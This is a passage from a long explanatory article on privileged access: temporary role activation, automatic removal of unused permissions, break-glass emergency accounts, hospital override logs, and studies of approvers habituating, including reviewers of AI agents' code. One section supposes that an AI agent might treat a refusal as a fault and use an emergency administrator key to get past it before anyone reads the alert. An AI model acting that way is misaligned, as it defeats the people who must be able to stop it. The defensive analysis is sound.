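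For the insurance company, the simplest method accounts for most of the reduction in hours. The stricter methods reduce what an intruder can do during the six hours that remain. None of them removes the list of people who may request access or the service that handles their requests.

### What withdrawal does not undo

When an access window ends, new uses of the role stop, but not always immediately. After PIM removes an assignment, Azure can take up to ten minutes to apply the change because it caches earlier results. For managed identities, the accounts Azure provides for programs, changes to group or role membership can take several hours to take effect.

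According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a change to an access policy typically takes two minutes to take effect in Google Cloud, but can take seven or longer. A change to group membership typically takes several minutes and can take hours. Google adds that removing someone from a group generally takes effect more slowly than adding them, which is a security drawback for organisations that manage temporary access through groups. A ten-minute delay hardly matters after a routine restore, but it matters a great deal when a company ends access early because it suspects that an intruder is using it.

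AWS lets a company configure sessions of up to 12 hours, which continue even if the user signs out of the portal where they began, so the overrun described earlier can grow from nearly one hour to nearly twelve. AWS's instructions for cutting off a user's access include several steps, one of which is removing the user's assignments to prevent new sessions. Disabling the user is not enough, because someone still signed in to the portal can keep starting sessions until an administrator removes the assignments.

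A network connection can also outlast the permission to open it. Microsoft sells a separate feature that keeps a virtual machine's remote administration ports closed and opens them for a limited time on request. It closes them again when the time is up, but according to Microsoft's *Just-in-time machine access*, connections that are already established "aren't interrupted". An engineer or intruder who connects in the last minute of the window can keep working after it ends.

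Ending someone's access does not take back the information they read during the window. In Azure, a person with write access to a web application can see its stored secrets, including the connection strings it uses to reach its database, which often contain a password. If the administrator's activation covers the company's claims website as well as the database, an intruder in her session could copy the password and use it the following week. PIM would show that the role had expired on time, but the password would keep working until someone changed it.

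Changes made during the window also stay in force, and the most dangerous are those that create new rights. Someone who activates the Owner role for an hour can assign a permanent role to a second account, and someone who activates a role that manages accounts can create a new account. When the window ends, PIM withdraws the activation but does not undo these changes.

Microsoft even recommends a lasting change of this kind for a legitimate purpose, removing all standing Owners from a subscription. Azure normally blocks the removal of a subscription's last Owner so that the subscription isn't left without one. But a person who is eligible for Owner can activate the role, remove the last permanent Owner, and then deactivate the role or let the activation expire. A person can therefore permanently change who controls a subscription without holding any permanent role on it.

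A company can limit these leftovers by shortening sessions, closing connections when a window ends and changing any password that the window exposed. Above all, it should check which accounts and role assignments appeared during a window. This check is probably more useful than shortening the window further, because a capable intruder can create an account in a minute.

### How common standing privilege still is

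The one per cent figure mentioned earlier comes from a survey that the vendor CyberArk (2026) published in January. CyberArk reported that 1 per cent have "fully implemented a modern Just-in-Time (JIT) privileged access model", and that 91 per cent of respondents said at least half of their privileged access was "always-on". The polling company Censuswide collected the answers in November 2025.

CyberArk describes the results as shares of organisations, but the respondents were individuals, including database administrators, software engineers and IT support staff. A respondent might know one team's arrangements well and guess at the rest. One per cent of the 500 respondents is about five people. The figure also depends heavily on the word "fully". Even a company that uses just-in-time access for every employee will usually have machine accounts with permanent rights, so a careful respondent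 there might reasonably have answered no.

The 91 per cent figure is more informative because it accounts for partial adoption and still shows that permanent access dominates. CyberArk's press release describes "always-on" access only as unrestricted and persistent access to sensitive systems, but even if the figure were far off, standing privilege would still be the norm among these respondents.

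The survey also suggests that many privileged accounts are outside any request system. Of the respondents, 54 per cent said their organisations discover unmanaged privileged accounts and secrets every week, and 63 per cent said employees bypass controls to move faster. An organisation cannot put an account on just-in-time access if it does not know the account exists.

The answer to such a question probably depends on who is asked. In Palo Alto Networks data reported by Help Net Security, senior executives believed that their companies enforced least privilege, while security practitioners disagreed. The executives were thinking mainly of human access and overlooked the accounts that belong to programs.

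## Automatic removal of unused permissions

Just-in-time access does little for an account that cannot request anything, such as the one used by the program that makes the insurance company's nightly backup. Automatic removal of unused permissions can cover such accounts because they don't have to do anything. Software records which permissions the program uses and removes the rest. The program still holds standing privileges, but fewer.

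An automatic removal system records each use of a permission and regularly compares that record with everything the account is allowed to do. It marks any permission the account has not used during an observation period, often 90 days, and then removes it, in some systems after a further delay. The account's owner needs a way to recover a permission removed by mistake, and the system then monitors the restored permission like any other.

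In effect, every permission becomes a renewable grant that each use extends for another 90 days. Nobody has to decide to remove a permission, which managers reviewing quarterly lists tend to avoid doing. Nobody has to understand the permission either. In an interview with the computing association USENIX (2018), Travis McPeak, a Netflix engineer who helped write an early removal tool, said that a security team doesn't work on all of a company's applications, so it doesn't know when one has changed and no longer needs some of its permissions.

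### Removal without a decision: Repokid and Android

McPeak's tool, Repokid, removes unused AWS permissions itself. According to its documentation, Netflix's *Repokid*, it reads AWS's record of which services each role has used, then removes the unused services from the role's policy, which lists what the role may do. By default it skips roles less than 90 days old. An operator can run a removal at once or schedule it, and by default a scheduled removal can go ahead after seven days. Repokid keeps a copy of each earlier policy so the operator can restore one.

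McPeak wrote in a conference talk abstract that the process took no manual effort from developers or the security team. A 2021 article in Security Boulevard, a security news site, gives the example of a new application that starts with a default set of permissions, which shrinks until only the permissions it uses remain. That goes further than the documentation, which describes removing access to whole services. By the documentation's description, a program that uses a storage service only to read files would keep the right to delete them.

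Repokid also needs a role in every AWS account it manages that can rewrite or delete other roles' policies, so anyone who took control of Repokid could add permissions as easily as remove them. The entry *Repokid* in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the last change to the code to July 2023, so Repokid is more useful as an early design than as a tool to adopt today.

Android, Google's phone operating system, does the same for apps. If the user doesn't open an app for a few months, Android resets its runtime permissions, which are those the app must prompt the user to grant, such as access to the camera or location. Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* that Google would extend the feature from Android 11 to versions as old as Android 6. The reset is on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later.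 The Register's *Google extends right-to-be-forgotten to app permissions on older Android devices* (2021) estimated that the change would affect about two billion devices.

Google confirmed to The Register that it deliberately left "a few months" vague so that apps could not game the limit. The default is 90 days in a copy of Android's settings code published by the e Foundation, which maintains its own version of Android, but some devices may use another value.

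Google's *App hibernation* explains that Android does not restore the permissions when the user reopens the app, so the user has to grant them again. This is little trouble, because the person who can restore a permission is holding the phone when the app needs it. But nobody is there to restore a permission that a backup program loses at two in the morning. This is probably why Google removes permissions automatically on phones but only recommends removal to its cloud customers.

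### AWS and Google Cloud: findings and recommendations

On AWS, IAM Access Analyzer looks for unused access (IAM stands for identity and access management). It reports idle roles, passwords and access keys, as well as unused permissions inside otherwise active roles, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*. AWS's *UnusedAccessConfiguration* lists 1 to 365 days as the range customers can choose for the observation period, and an AWS announcement of the feature gives the default as 90 days. Security Hub, an AWS product that collects security warnings, includes a version with a fixed 90-day period, described in AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*.

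Neither version removes anything itself. AWS provides a link to delete an unused role and proposes a smaller policy for a role with too many permissions, but every permission stays in place if nobody acts on the finding. Security Hub rechecks each finding every 24 hours and automatically closes it once the account uses the permission.

The analysis depends on a usage record that has gaps. Like TEAM's default records, AWS's record of individual actions leaves out operations on data, so it cannot show whether a program read or deleted files. It also omits the PassRole permission, which lets an account give a role to an AWS service and can be used to gain more privileges. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the tool does not examine service-linked roles, which belong to AWS's own services.

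Google Cloud's tool also leaves the change to the customer. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, the tool compares the permissions in a role with those the account used in, at most, the last 90 days. By default, it waits until an account has held the role for 90 days before making recommendations. For roles on a single project, the customer can shorten the wait to 30 or 60 days, but Google warns that the recommendations may then be less accurate.

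The recommendation may be to remove the role or replace it with a smaller one. A ready-made replacement leaves the account with at least a few unused permissions, and possibly many. A new custom role fits more closely, but the customer has to maintain it.

The tool also skips any role that carries a condition. Google's service for temporary access attaches a time condition to the roles it grants, so the tool will not report when a role that people activate for an hour is far too broad for their work.

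### Reviews in which silence removes access

In the quarterly review described earlier, the tool treated a manager's failure to respond as approval. Microsoft's *Create access reviews for groups and apps* lists four outcomes an organisation can choose in Microsoft Entra for people the reviewer has not dealt with by the deadline: leave their access unchanged, remove it, approve it, or follow the system's recommendation. Entra removes access automatically only if the organisation also turns on a setting that applies the results. Otherwise an administrator has to apply them by hand.

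Suppose a manager ignores an access review of forty people, fifteen of whom have not signed in for a month. If the review is set to approve access or leave it unchanged, all forty keep their access. If it is set to remove access, all forty lose it, including the twenty-five who may still be using it. If it is set to follow recommendations based on 30 days without a sign-in, as in an example in Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks*, only the fifteen inactive people lose access.

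Following the recommendations is the most sensible of the four settings when a manager doesn't answer, but the recommendations rely on sign-ins, which are weak evidence of need. An administrator who signs in every day to read her email looks active even if she hasn't used the database for months. Microsoft also counts non-interactive sign-ins, so software that signs in on her behalf may be enough to keep her access. The recommendations can also depend on whether a person's access differs from that of colleagues in the same reporting line, which would count against the only database administrator on a team.

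Removing access when a review gets no response is stricter, and Microsoft uses that setting in an example of a three-stage review of people who hold an exception. Each person must first confirm that they still need it, then their manager must agree, and then the group's owner. Holders who don't respond lose the exception. People who want to keep access therefore have to act, much as they do when they request just-in-time access.

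The stricter setting removes access if the manager never opens the review, but according to Microsoft, a reviewer who selects "Don't know" leaves the person's access in place. The setting also does not help when a manager selects everyone and approves them, in what Microsoft calls "often a checkbox exercise". Denying access may have no effect if the group is copied from a directory on the organisation's own servers, because Microsoft says Entra cannot change who belongs to such a group.

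| System | Observation period | Who removes an unused right |
|---|---|---|
| Repokid | 90 days by default, as the minimum age of a role | The software |
| Android | "A few months" (90 days in published code) | The phone |
| AWS IAM Access Analyzer | 1 to 365 days, 90 by default | The customer, after a finding |
| Google Cloud role recommendations | 90 days at most | The customer, after a recommendation |
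| Microsoft Entra access reviews | Set for each review, for example 30 days without a sign-in | The reviewer, or the software if the organisation chooses removal by default |

### How much goes unused

In *Reducing AWS Permission Explosion*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moolrajani (2023) showed a role with 763 permissions. Removing those for types of resource that the role never touched left 618, and removing further unused permissions left 476, a total reduction of about 38 per cent. The speaker chose this single role to illustrate a method, so the result doesn't show what is typical.

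Google Cloud's documentation gives an illustrative example of a much larger gap, in which a program used four of its role's 5,069 permissions in 90 days. The role, called Editor, is real. Google offers it to every customer and describes it as having more than 3,000 permissions, of which a program that only stores files would use a tiny fraction.

*Netflix's Layered Approach to Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise*, a slide deck by Bengtson and McPeak, states that applications "converge to least privilege" and that unused ones converge to zero permissions. The claim fits the way Repokid works, but it comes from the engineers who ran the tool. Counts of removed permissions also don't show how often a removal broke something, which a company would want to know before turning on such a tool.

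### A role with 200 permissions

Suppose the insurance company's backup program also does other maintenance, and its role has 200 permissions. In the 90 days to 30 September it used 12 of them: eight every night for the backup, three at the end of each month for reports, and one at the end of the quarter to archive old claims. It also needs permission to create a new database from a backup, but only for a recovery drill each October. It doesn't need the other 187.

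The table shows what happens if software removes each permission as soon as it has gone unused for the whole observation period.

| Observation period | Permissions removed | Permissions left | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 192 | 8 | Monthly reports, quarterly archive, yearly drill |
| 90 days | 189 | 11 | Quarterly archive, yearly drill |
| 365 days | 187 or 188 | 13 or 12 | The drill, unless it falls earlier in the year than the last one |
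| 400 days | 187 | 13 | Nothing, unless the drill is about five weeks late |

In the 90-day row, the program used the archive permission within the 90 days, but the software still removes it two days before the program needs it again, because the next quarter ends on 31 December, 92 days after 30 September. A 30-day period is too short for monthly reports for the same reason, since 31 October comes 31 days after 30 September. An observation period has to be somewhat longer than the interval between uses, so 100 days is much safer than 90 for quarterly work.

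A failed restore drill is the least harmful way to discover that a needed permission has been removed. If permissions are removed after 90 days without use, a backup program might lose in January its right to create a database from a backup. If nobody has noticed by the time a fault destroys the customer database in March, the program cannot restore it.

Longer periods avoid this but leave the 187 useless permissions in place for longer. If a thief steals the program's key six months after the company creates the role, the thief gets all 200 permissions with a 365-day period and 11 with a 90-day one. No single period suits both the nightly backup and the yearly drill. The longest period is 365 days in AWS's tool and 90 in Google's, so neither reliably covers a yearly event. For at least 400 days, AWS keeps a record of which services an account has used, so a customer could write its own longer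 check, at least for whole services.

### When use is a poor guide to need

The drill shows that an account can need a permission it hasn't used. Emergency permissions are especially likely to go unused, because a well-run company seldom restores a whole database or switches to a second site. Software that removes permissions based on how often they are used will therefore tend to remove the ones whose absence does the most harm.

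An account can also use a permission it doesn't need. If an intruder uses the backup program's key to copy customer files, the copying counts as use and helps preserve the permission to copy them. On Google Cloud, a person who opens a virtual machine's settings to change one of them also uses the permission to view the rest. The AWS record of service use includes attempts that AWS refused, so an account may appear to use a service it never reached.

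A script can defeat automatic removal by using permissions only to keep them. Google Cloud counts a call that tests whether an account has certain permissions as a use of all of them, so a short script could make a whole role look used without doing any work. An engineer might run such a script every month without malicious intent, to keep a quarterly archive job from failing again after it has twice lost its permissions. The result is much like automatically renewing every role whose holder is still on the payroll.

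Android's designers guarded against this by ignoring much of what an app does by itself. Google says that running a scheduled job or setting an alarm, for example, doesn't count as use. But it does count as use when another app on the phone connects to one of the app's services, so two apps from the same developer could presumably stop each other's permissions from being removed.

The usual reply to these objections is to allow exemptions. Repokid has an exemption list for roles that perform occasional actions "known to be required". But listing a role exempts all its permissions, so the maintenance program would keep its 187 useless permissions along with the one for the drill. On Android, an app can ask the user to exempt it, which makes sense for one that reports a child's location to a parent. Android also exempts some apps without asking, including any without an icon on the home screen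 or app list. Users are least likely to remember an app they can't see, so this exemption covers some of the permissions that most need checking.

Google Cloud instead uses machine learning to predict which permissions an account will probably need even though it hasn't used them lately, partly from combinations that other customers use together. In the example of the 5,069 permissions, it adds one to the four that the program used. The model might well connect making a backup with restoring one. But before training the model, Google Cloud discards patterns of use that do not appear often enough across its customers, so a permission that companies use once a year is likely to be under-represented in the training data.

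Quick restoration is a better answer, because it limits the harm from a mistaken removal, whatever the cause. The article in Security Boulevard mentions ConsoleMe, a self-service tool from Netflix that can grant new permissions. If an engineer can get a permission back in a minute, a short observation period does little harm during working hours. It does more harm at night, and more still when the fault that destroyed the database has also disabled the tool for restoring permissions. Repokid's rollback brings back an earlier version of the policy, so an engineer who rolls back to recover one permission may also return the 187 others until the next removal. A self-service tool that grants whatever a developer requests will also grant it to an intruder in the developer's account.

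For the yearly drill, the company can do better than an exemption by moving the right to create a database from the program's role to a separate role that the database administrator is eligible to activate. The program then holds only the 12 permissions it uses, under an observation period of 100 days, and the right to create a database is usable only during the drill or a real recovery. This works as long as somebody can still activate the role when the systems that grant access are down.

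## Break-glass accounts

To activate the recovery role, the insurance company's database administrator needs a working service to assign it, a second factor to prove her identity and, where the company requires one, an approver. Granting access on request adds these dependencies, and the incident that makes her access urgent may also disable one of them. Microsoft gives the example of administrators who have registered only phone calls and text messages as their second factor. If the mobile network goes down, none of them can activate a role.

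Its other examples include a failure of the organisation's own sign-in server, the departure of the last person with Global Administrator access, and the directory lockout described earlier, in which every administrator is only eligible for a role and nobody can approve a request to activate one.

Organisations therefore need a way around the request system. One solution is a break-glass account with permanent high privilege, which a few trusted people use only in emergencies. Another is an override, which lets an ordinary user get past a refusal but logs the event for later review. Hospitals often call this "breaking the glass" too, although it involves no special account.

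### Microsoft's guidance on emergency accounts

Microsoft advises organisations that use Entra ID to create at least two emergency access accounts and to give each a permanent active assignment to the Global Administrator role. If PIM failed, the holder of an eligible assignment could not activate it. Permanent accounts also solve the directory lockout, because whoever signs in to one can approve a colleague's request.

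Break-glass accounts must not depend on anything that might fail along with the ordinary accounts. They should exist only in Microsoft's cloud, have no link to an employee or an employee's phone, and use a different sign-in method from other administrator accounts. Microsoft adds that their credentials must not expire or be subject to any "automated cleanup due to lack of use". Otherwise the removal software described in the previous section could disable them.

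Microsoft also tells organisations to exempt the accounts from every Conditional Access policy that blocks or restricts sign-in, because a faulty policy could shut out all the administrators at once. The exemption removes protections that apply to less powerful accounts, such as a rule that allows sign-in only from company laptops. Microsoft asks the people who use the accounts to work from a designated secure workstation, but Conditional Access cannot enforce this on exempt accounts.

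Older advice also exempted an account from the second factor. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, a page from one of its workshops, still recommends this for at least one account, with a long random password. But on 15 October 2024, Microsoft began requiring a second factor for everyone who signs in to its main administration websites, including emergency accounts, as the security company NVISO (2024) warned. An organisation that follows the workshop page could find during an outage that the password alone no longer gives access to those websites. The current guidance recommends a passkey on a physical security key, or a certificate, either of which meets the requirement without a phone.

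The keys belong in fireproof safes in separate places, accessible only to authorised people. The workshop page adds that opening a safe should take more than one person. This makes theft by a single employee harder, but at least two people must then be available in an emergency. Because several people share each account, the sign-in log doesn't show who used it, so the company also needs a record of who opened the safe. Microsoft accepts individual emergency accounts as an alternative. These make it clear who acted and work from remote locations, but they require more permanent Global Administrators.

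Every use of a break-glass account should trigger an alert. In Microsoft's example, software searches the sign-in log at an interval the organisation chooses and notifies other administrators if it finds any sign-in to the account. A review team then saves the logs and decides whether the sign-in was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and whether the person's actions matched the purpose.

The organisation should test its break-glass accounts at least every 90 days and whenever the IT staff changes, checking that authorised staff can sign in and perform an administrative task, and that the alert works. Microsoft advises warning the people who monitor security before each drill. This prevents a false alarm, but staff could then mistake an intruder's use of the other account for the drill, so the warning should specify which account will be used and when.

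These accounts let staff repair the directory and the request system, but do not necessarily give access to the customer database. Microsoft notes that most organisations also need emergency accounts for their own servers and other critical systems. The insurance company would need to arrange similar emergency access to the subscription that holds its database.

### Letting clinicians override a refusal

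When in doubt, most safety-critical systems refuse access, whereas the rule in health care is to allow it, according to research by Lillian Rostad summarised in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, so clinicians must be able to bypass them in a crisis. A doctor who cannot see an unconscious patient's allergies may do more harm than one who reads a record without good reason.

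In the US, the HIPAA security rule, which protects electronic health records, requires hospitals to have procedures for "obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency" (eCFR, *Technical safeguards*). The rule does not specify a method, so either a break-glass account or an override could satisfy it. A separate standard requires hospitals to "record and examine activity" in their systems. Keeping a log that nobody reads would not fully meet this standard, although the rule does not specify how often hospitals must examine activity.

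According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, the override usually requires the clinician to give a justification, the system logs the access, and somebody reviews it later. DIPS, the Norwegian record system that Hystad studied, has two versions. A "green light" covers ordinary work that the access rules failed to foresee, and the user picks a reason from a list. A "blue light" is for emergencies, and gives the user access to nearly all of the patient's medical data after they write out a reason. Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14* requires organisations to document the justification for emergency access and follow up each case as a nonconformity, meaning a departure from procedure that needs an explanation.

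### How the exception becomes routine

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on overrides and found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions".

Rostad's figures from eight hospitals in central Norway, as reported by Hystad, show that staff granted themselves access 54,096 times in a single month, which was 17 per cent of all record openings. They used the separate emergency function 67 times. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. The two shares are compatible because staff open the same record many times in a month, and a single self-authorised opening is enough for a record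 to count towards the half.

Hystad's own data come from Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway, which had adopted newer rules that tie access to decisions about a patient's care. In August and September 2013, staff overrode these rules 33,577 times, or about 550 times a day. Most of the overrides were for office work that the rules had not allowed for, and only 180, roughly one in 190, were for emergencies. The most common reason, with 10,031 cases, was internal control or quality assurance. Secretaries averaged about 20 overrides each over the two months, compared with fewer than eight for senior doctors, and accounted for about a third of the total.

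The reasons people give also become less useful. Hystad cites a 2008 study at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, which found that a third of the staff who overrode most often did not consciously choose the reason they selected. The researchers interviewed 17 frequent users. About half called the step irritating, and the others said one gets used to it.

Results from Portugal are more mixed. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*, studied a hospital in Porto. Portuguese law restricts genetic test reports to a defined group of staff, but until April 2009 the hospital's record system let everyone open them. From May 2009, anyone outside the group saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason before continuing. Over the next 44 months, people outside the group tried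 to open reports 5,608 times and gave up at the warning in 45 per cent of cases.

That figure may overstate how strongly the warning deterred people. Nearly everyone who gave up closed the browser instead of pressing the button to decline, and the researchers suspect that some tried again. People outside the authorised group still made 3,071 successful openings, against 567 by authorised staff. Their share of the total, 84 per cent, was the same as before the warning existed.

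The three heaviest users in Porto gave the same reason for four years. One of them overrode the warning 131 times, each time claiming to belong to the authorised group. The hospital should have added this person to the group if the claim was true, or a reviewer should have noticed long before the hundredth override that it was false.

The same pattern occurs with medicines as well as records. Many hospitals keep medicines in locked cabinets that release a drug after a pharmacist has checked the prescription, and nurses can override the check when a patient can't wait. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports that overrides are unnecessarily frequent. It mentions "habitual overriding" and lists queues and insufficient training among the possible causes.

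Most of these logs are more than ten years old, and a clinician meets far more unforeseen cases in a day than a Global Administrator does in a year. The logs are therefore weak evidence of how often companies misuse emergency accounts, but they do show what happens to an exception when ordinary work depends on it.

### What keeps an exception rare

Break-glass access stays rare only if the normal route works. In Porto, about half of the free-text reasons users gave were that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. Staff at Sørlandet ranked rules that did not match their work among their main difficulties. Rostad's thesis also concludes that access rules should follow the process of care. For the insurance company, this means approvers have to answer quickly at night as well as by day. If approval can take 24 hours and a colleague can open the safe in five minutes, engineers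 will soon be using the safe every week.

Emergency access also has to be rare for anyone to review every case. At two minutes each, reviewing the overrides at Sørlandet would have taken more than 18 hours a day, while reviewing the 180 emergency cases would have taken about six minutes a day. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, simulated the problem for a fictional hospital and concluded that a large hospital could not feasibly audit every entry, and that checking even a few per cent would be a very large job. A company that tests two emergency accounts every quarter expects only eight sign-ins a year, so it can investigate any others.

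Software can narrow a large log, but it is not clear how much it misses. In a trial at Oslo University Hospital that Hystad describes, a program analysed about 7.3 million record openings and gave 150 a particularly high score for unusual behaviour, and managers followed up 29 of them. Yet 14 per cent of health workers in one Norwegian survey and 18 per cent in another admitted having read a record without a professional reason. Hystad thinks the gap between the trial and survey results needs explaining. Logging can also deter staff from necessary reading. In one of the surveys, 5 per cent of 395 respondents said they had at least once not read something they should have, because the system would record it.

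Detection has to be certain, which is harder with a Global Administrator than with a nurse, because the administrator may be able to switch off the alert before the next scheduled search of the log. The company should therefore send the sign-in records to a system that the emergency accounts do not control. It should also test the alert, because a month without alerts could mean either that nobody used the accounts or that the alert is broken.

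The company has to secure the account again after each use. If someone reads a password aloud during an outage, everyone who heard it can control the directory until the password changes. Microsoft's workshop page recommends changing credentials every 90 days and after staff changes, which could leave such a password valid for nearly three months. Changing it as soon as the emergency ends is safer. A physical security key is less of a problem because its holder can't easily copy it. The company only needs to return the key to the safe, change the safe's combination if too many people learned it, and check that nobody registered a second key or a phone during the emergency.

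### Emergency accounts and AI agents

Microsoft's guidance on emergency accounts does not mention AI agents, but one can infer from the purpose of these accounts that they should belong to the people who may have to stop an agent, and never to the agent itself.

An emergency account works when the request system fails, but also when the system has refused a request. People are expected to use the account only in the first case. An agent might treat a refusal as a fault to work around, and with a Global Administrator's key it would succeed. It could also finish before anyone read the alert, so a later review that deters people through fear of its outcome would do little to prevent the damage.

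People need the break-glass account most when the agent has disrupted the usual approval process, for instance by changing the approvers or flooding them with requests. Its credentials must therefore be kept where the agent cannot reach them, such as in a safe. A shared file or chat message is not suitable if the agent can read the company's files and messages.

*Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account* (2025) suggests giving the Global Administrator role to an application, as a backup for when the ordinary emergency accounts fail. Administrators disagreed about the idea, and a poll with 817 votes showed no clear consensus. The application does not act by itself, because its private key stays inside a hardware device that a person must have in order to sign in. The arrangement suits an AI agent only if the agent has no access to the device.

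There is a reasonable case for letting software act in an emergency, since an agent could begin restoring the customer database while staff were still driving to the safe. The company can get most of that speed by giving the agent a role that permits only this recovery. If the agent makes a mistake, someone with the emergency key can still withdraw the role.

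## How repeated approval weakens scrutiny: the evidence

The hospital logs from Norway and Portugal show that overriding the access rules had become routine, but they don't show why. The remedy depends on the cause. Changing how a message looks may get an approver who has stopped noticing it to look again, but it won't help an approver who cannot tell a good request from a bad one.

### Four causes of rubber-stamping

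Suppose the insurance company requires approval for the Contributor role, and a team leader has approved all of the last 300 requests. An intruder using the database administrator's session then requests the role, and the team leader approves that too. There are several plausible explanations for this approval.

An approver who misses a false request after 300 good ones may have habituated to this particular message. He may be tired from answering messages since eight in the morning and paying less attention to everything. He may have decided that, after so many good requests, checking another is not worth his time. Or he may have read the request carefully and found nothing wrong, because a false request looks much like a true one and he has never seen a false one. Rarity alone makes detection harder. People who search X-ray images for weapons or tumours tend to miss a larger share of them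 when there are few to find.

| Cause | What changes in the approver | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | He responds less to one familiar prompt | He catches more bad requests when the prompt looks different, and his other work is as good as before |
| Fatigue | He pays less attention to everything | He also does worse on new prompts and unrelated tasks, and improves after a rest |
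| Justified trust | He expects less risk from one requester | That requester's record really is good, he still checks other people, and he checks more after an error |
| Rare or hidden bad cases | Nothing | A fresh approver misses them on the first day, and catches more with better information or more frequent bad cases |

Trust is the only one of the four that can be reasonable. If a check takes two minutes and one request in 10,000 is bad, the team leader spends about 333 hours checking for each bad request he could catch. That is too much if the harm is a misplaced file, but probably worth it if the harm is the loss of the customer database. The 300 good requests are evidence about the administrator but little evidence about whether someone else is using her account today, so even well-earned trust in her is a poor reason to skip a check meant to catch someone who has stolen her account.

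Trust is also hard to distinguish from inattention. A company can test its approvers by submitting false requests, but an approver who sensibly skips most checks will miss a false request just as an inattentive one will. To tell them apart, the company also needs to know how often real requests were bad.

In practice, several causes act together. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched an AI agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were.

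### Repeated security warnings

Habituation is the easiest of the four to measure, because researchers can show people the same image repeatedly and record how their eyes and brains respond. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues reported that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, and dropped further after that.

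Much the same team ran a longer study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), in which Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated the severity of the warnings among them. Half of the warnings looked the same every time, while the rest kept their text but varied in appearance, with a symbol, a red background or a movement as they opened.

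Each day, participants also saw 20 new images of ordinary software. These let the researchers distinguish habituation from fatigue, since fatigue should weaken responses to every image and habituation only to the repeated ones.

Participants' attention to the warnings fell within each session and across the week. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, about a fifth fewer. Within a session, each repetition of an unchanging warning reduced this number by about 0.31, compared with about 0.20 for a warning that changed its appearance. Attention partly recovered after a night without the warnings. The eye-tracking data suggested that this recovery shrank over the week, but the brain scans did not confirm it.

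The scanner experiment required no decisions, so the researchers ran a second one in which people installed apps on mobile devices over three weeks. Participants saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, and they heeded substantially fewer by the end. The decline was slower among those whose warnings changed appearance. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), a summary from the researchers' own university, reports that slight changes of appearance helped people heed warnings 20 per cent more of the time.

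This is more relevant to an approver than the brain scans are. A team leader could easily receive five access requests a day, and the participants' compliance declined at that frequency even though they had every night to recover.

Earlier experiments had similar results, though each took place in a single session. According to Vance and colleagues, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people a message many times in quick succession, and only 14 per cent noticed at once when its text changed. In a later experiment by the same group, showing a message more often cut the share who noticed a change to about a third.

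Varying the appearance of a request is therefore an easy way to regain some attention, but it has limited value because looking longer at an access request doesn't reveal whether the requester is telling the truth about what they want. By contrast, a warning about a malicious website usually describes the danger, so looking at it is most of what a person needs to do.

### Seven months of reviewing code from AI agents

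*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of repeated approval at work, examined 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing software. A pull request is a proposed change to code, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only comment. The reviews took place over about seven months of 2025 and came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

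The researchers split each person's reviews at the midpoint. Reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of requests in the first half and 36.8 per cent in the second, while the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Approval rates rose for 52 per cent of reviewers, fell for 28 per cent, and did not change for the rest.

Sorting the reviews into ten groups by how many the reviewer had already done gives a larger rise, from 27.9 per cent in the first group to 42.4 per cent in the last. The comparison of halves is more reliable because it measures each person against their own earlier record. The last of the ten groups may include a larger share of reviews by frequent reviewers, depending on how the researchers drew the boundaries.

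Reviewers also wrote less. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the first group and the last, from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and the number of words in them fell by slightly more. The typical wait between the opening of a request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time in the queue, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading.

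The study's checks rule out two simple explanations for the rise in approvals of agents' requests, that the changes had become smaller and that reviewers had become more lenient in general. The typical size of a pull request stayed the same. To test for general leniency, the researchers collected reviews of human-written code from the same projects, with 728 reviewers in both sets. In January, reviewers approved 37.8 per cent of human requests and 30.7 per cent of the agents' requests. By June, they approved 29.1 per cent of human requests, about ten points below the agents' rate. The July comparison is unreliable because the number of human requests dropped sharply after June.

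Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this pattern best, mainly because approval rose as comments fell. This was also true of individuals. People whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while people whose rate stayed steady wrote about as many.

Better code would have the same effect, which weakens this argument. A reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write and more reason to approve. The researchers did not measure code quality, and all four of the main agents received updates during 2025. They acknowledge that if the agents improved, the rising approval would be rational. Counting the faults discovered later in approved code would help distinguish habituation from trust. If the share of faulty approvals rose with a reviewer's experience, habituation would be the likelier cause, whereas a steady or falling share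 would favour trust.

Although these reviewers became less demanding, they still approved fewer than half of the agents' requests at the end of the period.

### What a 93 per cent approval rate means

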